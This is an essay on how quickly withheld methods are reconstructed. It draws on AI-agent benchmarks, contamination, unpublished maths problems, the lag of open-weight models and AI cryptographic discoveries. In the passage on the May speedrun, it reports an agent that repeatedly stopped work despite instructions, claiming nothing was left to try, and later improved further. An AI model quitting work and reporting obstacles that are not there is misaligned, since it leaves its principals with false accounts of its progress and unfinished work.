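Nobody can observe how long DeepSeek would have taken to build R1 without OpenAI's earlier announcement. Researchers can get closer to such a comparison with an *AI agent*, a language model that writes and runs programs by itself over many steps. They can give the same model the same problem with more or less information and compare the results.

### The speedrunning benchmark

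*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three between June 2024 and May 2025. The code for every record is public, so the researchers knew exactly what had changed at each step. They excluded one record that came only from a software upgrade, leaving 19 successive improvements.

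In each task, an agent received the code of one record and tried to match the speed of the next. It got no hint, or some combination of three descriptions of the improvement:

- pseudocode, which sets out the steps of the change in a form close to a program
- an explanation in prose
- a text in the style of a short research paper

All three state the method, so they are more like a leaked recipe than the hints a rival usually has to work from.

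The researchers tested four models, five ways of searching for a better program and six combinations of descriptions. They ran every setup three times on each of the 19 tasks, for a total of 6,840 runs that lasted about ten hours each on average.

They measured success by the *fraction of speed-up recovered*:

(old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

Suppose the old record is 10 minutes and the new one is 8. An agent that gets the time down to 9.2 minutes scores 40%, because it has saved 0.8 of the 2 minutes. An agent that changes nothing scores zero, and one that slows the program to 10.5 minutes scores −25%. The agent doesn't have to use the same method as the human contestants, although programs more like theirs tended to score higher.

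Without a description, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The table shows the results with descriptions, averaged over the five ways of searching.

| Model | Pseudocode | Prose | Short paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 41% | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 7% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 19% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 13% | 9% | 18% | 23% |

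The best result was 46%, which o3-mini reached when given all three descriptions and using one of the five search methods. With the other four methods, it did worse when given all three descriptions than when given pseudocode alone, so the 46% may be partly luck.

DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single description than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it tried to make the complicated changes described and produced faulty code, whereas without a description it often left the program as it was. Extra information also lowered scores in another test. One record depended on a software tool that may not have been in two of the models' training data, so the researchers gave them its documentation. R1's score on that record fell from 9% to 7%, and o3-mini's from 10% to 6%. These agents evidently could not ignore a true hint, unlike the searcher in the simple search model, who can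 always do so and therefore can't be hurt by one.

### Ideas and implementation

The prose and pseudocode hints described the same improvements, so either one gave an agent the idea. Prose alone raised o3-mini's score little or not at all, while pseudocode, which turned the idea into a procedure, roughly doubled it. Even with pseudocode, o3-mini recovered no more than half of the speed-up, mostly because it could not write a working program as fast as the original. Some of the shortfall may come from the descriptions, which R1 drafted and people checked, since a short description can omit an important detail.

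The researchers also had o3-mini work through the improvements in order, building on its own code instead of the human contestants'. It had all three descriptions each time. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human code, it recovered 60% of the second.

A rival that is several secret improvements behind faces this harder version of the task. It has to build the second improvement on its own attempt at the first, so a flaw that hardly matters at first can spoil the later steps. But this experiment tested only one of the four models, and all four date from early 2025 or before.

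### Newer models on a similar task

In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect tested 18 newer models on another version of the speedrun. Contestants try to minimise training steps instead of minutes, and can change little except the *optimiser* (the rule that adjusts the weights during training) and its settings. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the agents had no internet access and no description of any improvement. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600.

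| Model | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed by its best run | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

After one day without a description, Fable 5 had closed about the same share of its gap as o3-mini had with pseudocode. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks differ and Prime Intellect reported each model's best run, not its average. Results also depend on the test. On NanoGPT-Bench, another benchmark Prime Intellect cites, agents with 2.7 days and no internet recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. Still, the finding that agents achieve little without a description no longer holds for the strongest models.

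Most of the models came up with similar ideas. The stronger models did better mainly because they ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests before deciding, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after one bad result. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

Agents in 42 of about 100 runs also discovered a practical detail that Prime Intellect had deliberately kept from them. Running the same program twice from the same random starting point gives slightly different results, because the chips do not do the arithmetic in exactly the same way each time. Several agents redesigned their tests around this. Among human engineers, it would probably be tacit knowledge.

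None of the agents produced a fundamentally new method. An earlier experiment suggests that they depend heavily on published ideas. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could read the human contestants' latest submissions, and Opus reached 2,930 steps, beating a human record of 2,990. When the company required every idea to be new, neither model could improve on the starting program. This condition is harsher than having no hints, since the agents had to avoid everything they already knew.

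GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments. In May, with access to the human submissions and the other agent's notes, it reached 2,950 steps. In August, without them, it reached only 3,234. On the August scale, the May result closed 49% of the gap and the August result closed 8%. The extra information probably explains part of the difference, but in May GPT-5.5 also had far more time and computing power, and people stepped in when it got stuck.

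In early 2025, agents often had the idea but could not implement it. By mid-2026, the best agents could implement most ideas in this small field, as they also did in the ECDSA.Fail contest, but they seldom came up with an entirely new one. This may not limit them much when they reconstruct an undisclosed method, because the ideas behind such methods have often already been published.

### Working from a whole paper

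Other tests give the agent a complete research paper and ask it to reproduce the results. The best known is PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It uses 20 machine-learning papers, and agents may not look at the original code. The best agent at the time scored 21%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhD students and graduates reached 41% after 48 hours. Researchers were still using the test in 2026, but *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) put the cost of one full evaluation at about $832, which limits how often they can repeat it.

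*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) applied the same approach to other sciences. Despite its name, it is a separate test. It used 93 papers in areas such as antennas, optics, chemistry and robotics, and gave agents the simulation software that specialists use. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, scored 59% on average and fully reproduced (scored above 90% on) only 13 of the 93 results. No agent fully reproduced the results of 71 other papers.

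The agents were fairly good at building models and running simulations, but worse at showing that the output supported the paper's claim. GPT-6 Astra scored 73%, 69% and 53% on these three stages. Some simulations ran without errors but represented the wrong physical system. Average scores by field ranged from 34% for radio filters to 84% for computational materials science.

In many fields, agents therefore still have a lot to do even when given a published method. But low scores for full reproduction are partly due to strict marking, which covers an agent's records as well as its results. A company copying a rival's antenna would only care whether the antenna worked.

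### When the model may have read the answer

A model can seem to rediscover a method, such as staged cooling for chocolate, when it has already read about it. This problem is called *contamination*. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes several forms, four of which involve the training data.

1. Direct contamination. The test question and its answer were in the model's training data.
2. Derivative contamination. The test itself stayed secret, but the model had read the textbook that the researcher used to write it.
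3. Temporal contamination. Someone published the method before the developer finished collecting training data, so the model already knows it as a fact.
4. Distributional contamination. The question is new, but it follows such a familiar pattern that the model can answer without the reasoning that the researcher wants to test.

The speedrun records were public, and the models Zhao and colleagues tested may have been trained on some of them. That would have raised the scores, so it can't explain why they were low. It could explain part of Fable 5's 82%, because Prime Intellect cut off the internet but could not remove what the models had learned in training. If Fable 5 was trained only on the general literature on optimisers, its result is still a fair guide to what a well-read rival could do, but it is much weaker evidence about reconstruction if the training data included the record-holders'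 own code.

Researchers often use only material newer than the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data is supposed to end. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) explains why this precaution may not be enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a cutoff of January 2025, but Google released it in February 2026. The cutoff usually describes only the first and largest stage of training, and developers may add newer text in later stages. The training data could therefore have included the IPhO exam, which was held in July 2025.

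*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings about AI, compared their performance on findings published before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the agents did not do consistently better on the older findings. This is weak evidence that they weren't relying on memory, because the groups were small and both would be contaminated if the newer findings had leaked in during later training.

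Wu and colleagues instead let their agents read the published result in the paper, but knowing it did almost nothing for their scores, because the examiners deleted each agent's output, reran its program from scratch without internet access, and graded only what the program produced. This tests implementation well, but not whether an agent could have had the idea.

The strictest design would remove a result from the training data and then ask the model to find it. For example, a developer could train a model only on text from before the discovery. This is expensive, and a model trained on much less text might fail for that reason alone. With a more recent discovery, the developer would also have to remove everything that mentions or builds on it. None of the tests described here used this design.

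### Problems with unpublished answers

Answers that nobody has published are easier to use. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released *First Proof*, a set of ten problems from their own research. They had solved the problems but not published the proofs. According to *First Proof* (2026), they posted the answers encrypted and promised to release them on 13 February, so that people could try the problems first.

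OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten First Proof problems (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reported that the company thought at least five of its proofs were likely to be correct. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, covered attempts by OpenAI, academic researchers and amateurs. But the participants ran the tests themselves, and nobody verified how much people had helped the models.

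That help can be easy to overlook. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's account of early reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic checked, some of these turned out to be "reliable execution of a human-specified approach", which means someone had in effect given the model a direction hint.

The organisers of First Proof were stricter with their second set of ten problems. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the precautions:

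- The mathematicians could not discuss the problems with an AI system unless its provider had agreed to keep no record.
- They tried each problem on several leading models in advance, under that condition, and discarded two problems that followed quickly from published work. The models solved none of the ten that remained.
- The organisers ran the final tests themselves, with no human help after the start.
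- Thirty mathematicians marked the proofs without knowing which system had written them.

Four AI systems took the test in late May and early June. Together they solved seven of the ten problems, counting proofs that needed only minor corrections. This is strong evidence that AI systems can rediscover unpublished results, especially because the organisers had picked problems that other models had just failed to solve.

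The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar one, and several attempts borrowed the author's wording and labels without citing the paper. The answer had been withheld, but the earlier paper revealed the idea behind it, much as Google's 2025 paper gave Schrottenloher the core of a method that Google was keeping secret. But on another problem, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made much progress on a problem in metric geometry.

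AI companies can also set problems from their own unpublished work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one such test, CoBench. The model receives the company's code, internal messages and documents as they stood on a past date, and must find the cause of a fault that engineers diagnosed later. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5.

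OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test with 41 real faults in research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78%. In both tests the model has to find a fault, which is usually a narrower task than inventing a method. The task also normally reveals that a fault exists. The exceptions are six tasks in OpenAI's test, in which the model has to rediscover bad behaviour or a badly designed training task without being told what to look for.

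### Testing a feasibility hint alone

Researchers could measure the effect of a feasibility hint by giving agents the same problem with and without the statement that someone has solved it. They would choose at random which runs include the statement and keep everything else the same, including the model and time limit. None of the experiments above did this. Prime Intellect told all of its agents in August that a better method existed. In First Proof, all the entrants knew that each problem had a fairly short proof, of at most five pages in the first set and eight in the second.

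Even if an agent isn't told that a problem has a solution, it may assume so because the problem is in a test, as Dantzig did with the problems on the blackboard. The agents without the hint would then have a weaker version of it. Researchers could avoid this by mixing in problems that nobody has solved and telling every agent that some may have no solution. Test designers sometimes include such problems by accident. OpenAI dropped an older set of research questions after finding that some could not be solved under the test conditions.

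The experiment would also have to be fairly large. If the statement raised the success rate from 40% to 50%, researchers would need almost 400 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A big laboratory could do that many, since Zhao and colleagues had 1,140 runs for each combination of descriptions. But repeated runs on the same problem aren't fully independent, so researchers would need many different problems too.

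Knowing that a better result is possible might help an agent, because agents sometimes give up. In the May speedrun, Claude repeatedly stopped work after concluding that it had nothing useful left to try, despite instructions to continue. At one point, having reached 3,100 steps, it wrote that "every marginal lever" was exhausted. It later got to 2,930. Prime Intellect had given it newer human results by then, so persistence explains only part of the improvement. But an agent that knew 2,930 was possible would have had a good reason not to stop at 3,100.

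Even a well-designed experiment with AI agents would miss part of how a feasibility hint affects people, because the researchers decide in advance how long each agent works. Outside the experiment, a manager who learns that a method is feasible might fund another year of work, or a team that would otherwise have stayed out might start on the problem.

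## How long withholding a method delays others

The experiments with AI agents measure how much a hint raises the success rate, but a company deciding whether to publish a method wants to know how many months it would gain by keeping it secret.

### How soon rivals find out

In ordinary industry, information about new technology seems to reach rivals fairly quickly. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Mansfield counted information that reached rivals by any route, not only through spying or unauthorised disclosure.

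Suppose the chocolate maker spends five years developing its heat-proof bar. On these averages, the rival hears about the project in the first or second year and knows how the bar is made about a year after the launch. According to Mansfield's earlier study with Schwartz and Wagner, imitation takes about 70% as long as the original work, or three and a half years in this case. Even if the rival started only at the launch, it would know the method for the last two and a half of those years, so secrecy would delay it by one year at most.

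Firms can't directly see what their rivals know, so some of the answers were probably guesses. The answers also describe industries where engineers change jobs and anyone can buy the product. Government secrets such as GCHQ's encryption methods lasted longer.

### Lead times in the other cases

The table gives the lead time for each case, counted both from the first success and from the first public news of it.

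| Case | Status of the method | Lead from first success | Lead from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with two primes (GCHQ, then Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | Secret | 3 years 5 months | No announcement |
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM, then Shamir) | Secret, with traces in a published cipher | About 15 years | No announcement |
| 17-inch crystal (Harshaw, then Bicron) | Secret, then partly leaked | About 4 years | Unknown |
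| B-29 bomber (United States, then Soviet Union) | Secret, but the Soviets had the aircraft | 4 years 8 months | Unknown |
| Hydrogen bomb (United States, then Soviet Union) | Hinted at | 3 years | About 3 years |
| Flaw in the internet's naming system (Kaminsky, then Dullien) | Hinted at | Unknown | 13 days |
| Quantum circuits (Google, then Schrottenloher) | Hinted at | About 1 year | 2 months |
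| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, then Baker's group, which came close) | Hinted at | Unknown | 6.5 months |
| Reasoning models (OpenAI's o1, then DeepSeek's R1) | Hinted at | Perhaps 18 months | 130 days |
| Olympiad proofs (OpenAI, then DeepSeek) | Hinted at | Unknown | 131 days |
| AlphaFold 3 (DeepMind, then Chai Discovery) | Published without the code | Unknown | 4 months |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, then DeepMind) | Mostly published | About 11 months | 7 months |

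The two longest leads without any announcement come from cryptography in the 1970s. Few people outside governments worked on the subject then, so secrecy may not be the only reason the leads lasted. Among the AI cases, publication made no obvious difference. Chai Discovery could read DeepMind's paper and took four months to match its results, about as long as DeepSeek took to match o1 from hints. The cases are too few and the tasks too different to conclude that publishing never helps, but they do show that lead time is a poor measure of how much secrecy delayed others.

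### Separating secrecy from everything else

A rival needs time to build things even when it knows exactly what to build. The delay that secrecy causes is therefore

actual lead time − estimated lead time if the holder had published everything

In the earlier example, the chocolate maker had its bar in March 2020 and the rival had one in September 2021, a lead of 18 months. If the rival would still have needed 11 months with the full recipe, five to install cooling equipment and six to train its staff, then secrecy delayed it by seven months. The time a rival would have needed with the recipe is always an estimate, and the calculated delay depends on it. If that time could have been anywhere from 8 to 14 months, secrecy caused a delay of between 4 and 10 months.

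The chocolate maker could also have kept the bar off the market and told nobody. If the rival would then have taken 40 months, launching the bar sped the rival up by 22 months, while guarding the recipe delayed it by only seven. Anyone who announces a result but withholds the method should estimate both effects.

The share of a delay that secrecy explains varies widely between cases. OpenAI had published most of GPT-3's method, so secrecy explains little of the seven months that DeepMind took. Others could have copied Google's quantum circuits within days if Google had published them, so withholding them explains nearly all of the two months after the announcement.

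The *DAPO* researchers passed DeepSeek's score on a smaller model two months after R1's paper appeared, which is a rough guide to how long a rival needs when it has a good description. If DeepSeek would also have needed two months with a full account of o1, secrecy accounts for about 70 of the 130 days. Measured only to DeepSeek's preview, which came out after 69 days, the delay is little more than a week. Billaud's estimate that Cook's tip saved the French one or two months depends just as heavily on a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

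### The gap between closed and open-weight models

People often treat the lag between the best closed AI models and the best open-weight ones as a measure of how well the leading companies keep their secrets. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag from the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as well as a given open model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to the day the open model's weights became public.

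| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, 29 days after its weights were released, but by then it was 93 days behind. The model had not changed, but the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

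Other measures give different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months for models released since January 2026, using an index that combines many tests; its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks written after R1's release, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them to well-known tests, or that the questions get into the training data. Yet Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 in October on another index from Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

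Some of the lag comes from when companies release their models. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before it published the weights. Raschka points out that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make their real lead longer.

Computing power explains another part of the delay. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, a figure it labels speculative, and that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many. Kimi K2.5 came out five and a half months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with GPT-5's 150. Even if Moonshot had known every detail of GPT-5's training in August 2025, it might not have had the chips to repeat it. Since it came close to GPT-5's score with much less computing, it must have had efficient methods, distilled outputs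 or both.

According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese models, was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead given their developers' much greater computing power. He also thought closed models were usually more robust than open ones with similar scores. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he suggested that closed laboratories might gain a clear advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. A rival that knew this technique might still lack the users to provide that feedback.

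Nobody has published a good estimate of how long the lag would be if the closed laboratories disclosed all their methods, so the part of the lag caused by secrecy can't be calculated. It could be anything from a few days to most of the three or four months. Distillation complicates the estimate further because it lets a rival catch up on abilities while the method stays secret.

### What AI laboratories keep back

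Leading AI companies publish test scores, prices and safety reports, but usually not their training data, the details of their reinforcement learning or the size of their models. Many also hide their models' raw reasoning text, as OpenAI did with o1. Google and Anthropic switched to showing summaries of it in 2025. A rival could use the raw text to train its own model, which is called distillation, or study it for signs of how the developer trained the original model.

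METR's assessment of Anthropic shows some of what one company considers sensitive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), quotes METR's list of what it saw. Anthropic gave METR measurements from each stage of training, the computing power used in each area, scores of unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. To avoid helping rivals, Anthropic then redacted most of the key evidence and an analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis would have shown competitors which problems were worth working on, even if it described no methods.

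METR had secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended heavily on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly which evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

The redactions matter because an earlier public document gave a slightly different picture from a private one. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of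 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Admitting this uncertainty in public seems unlikely to have helped a competitor build anything.

### The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026

In November 2026, people began to speculate that AI companies were withholding results that could weaken encryption. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had argued that the companies were almost certainly withholding at least one "bombshell". On 28 November, Cook gave a reason to doubt this in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (2026).

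Two days later, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on part of *post-quantum cryptography*, systems designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack has no practical effect on current security. Separately, on 2 December, three US agencies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", though these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum systems.

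Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported that the agencies named neither the companies nor the affected systems. At first, outsiders could not tell whether the agencies meant Anthropic's published attack. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that it was a separate discovery about systems in current use, adding that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the systems or say whether the discovery involved quantum computers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, cites press reports that unpublished findings by both OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warnings. These events fit Aaronson's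 prediction better than Cook's doubt.

Outsiders started guessing at the reason for the NSA's notice within hours. In the LessWrong post *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP*, orthonormal (2026) took the notice as strong evidence that AI had found a fundamentally faster way to solve one or both of the mathematical problems behind most current encryption. A reader replied that it could equally mean an agency was about to have a working quantum computer.

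Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, used the NSA's recommendations to infer which cryptography the discovery affects. For systems that cannot yet be upgraded, the agency recommended the strongest options on a list it issued in 2015. That list omits the smaller form of elliptic-curve cryptography common on the internet, so Wang concluded that the discovery affects this form. Wang also cited other technical posts, including one from Google, and a newspaper report that RSA was unaffected.

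This inference relies on a telling silence, and the NSA's list supports it only weakly, because the agency might have given the same advice without any discovery. It had not approved the smaller form for its most sensitive systems for over a decade. Matishak and Martin also note that the NSA did not describe the methods it wanted removed as broken or weakened. Even if Wang is right about the system, that is only a direction hint. By 5 December, no outsider appeared to have published the method itself.

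Outsiders also have the hint that AI found the weakness. Only a few kinds of cryptography are in wide use, so a laboratory with a strong enough model can have it examine each one. If OpenAI and Anthropic found the same weakness separately, a third laboratory could probably find it too, but the reports don't establish whether the two companies' findings overlap.

### Whether withholding is worth it

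In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) proposed a way to judge whether publishing a dangerous result helps attackers more than defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether more people would work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, because the maker can write a fix and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume the same holds for their work, since a society can't install a fix against, say, convincing fake text.

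Post-quantum encryption is a solution to the December discoveries, but it is spreading slowly. The US government's deadlines for switching its most important systems are 2030 and 2031, and Britain's is the end of 2030. None of the leads since 2020 in the table above lasted longer than about 18 months, so this secret would have to last more than twice as long to cover the whole change. Withholding could still help a good deal in the meantime, because every month of delay allows more systems to switch. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Delay does much less for messages sent before the change, because the NSA warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to read later.

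A delay of weeks can be enough when a fix is quick, which is why Kaminsky asked for a month of silence about a flaw in the internet's naming system. But AI is shortening the time available. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Once a fix is public, others can work out the flaw from it, so the finder's silence no longer protects users.

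Supporters of withholding also argue that details matter more than ideas, so a holder can warn people about a result while withholding the dangerous part. The TEA laser and the *DAPO* team's difficulties with R1's recipe support this. But withholding details protects a holder mainly against weak rivals, and the argument gets weaker each year because agents can fill in missing details by experiment. Gidney's objection that refusing to share a solution attracts more searchers also applies to the December warnings, because governments draw attention to a result when they tell everyone to hurry. The agencies may have had no quieter way to get thousands of organisations to act.

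Secrecy also achieves less if the people it is meant to stop already know. Wang suspects that the NSA has known of the weakness since at least 2015 and is speaking up only because AI models can now find it. As a precedent, the NSA apparently knew about differential cryptanalysis before IBM did. Whitehouse said the discovery is new, which counts against Wang's theory, but he learned of it from the Americans and may know only what they told him.

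The argument about AI training methods is more about keeping a lead than repairing defences. People who want the United States to stay ahead of China often call for better protection of "algorithmic secrets", meaning unpublished improvements in model design and training. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), a leak of these secrets is the worst case at first, but stolen weights matter more once AI helps with much of the research. In the scenario, China could speed up its research by nearly 50% by stealing the weights of a model called Agent-1. But algorithmic secrets are hard to keep. Many, like the techniques in *DAPO*, take only a sentence or two to explain, so staff can give them away by talking to friends or changing jobs.

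A lead of a few months may matter more than it used to. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before. Faster improvement also strengthens the case for outside checking, because the public has less time to react if a company misjudges its own progress.

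Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress obtain the full version. Legislators could then check METR's conclusions without the evidence going directly to competitors, though each additional reader could leak it.
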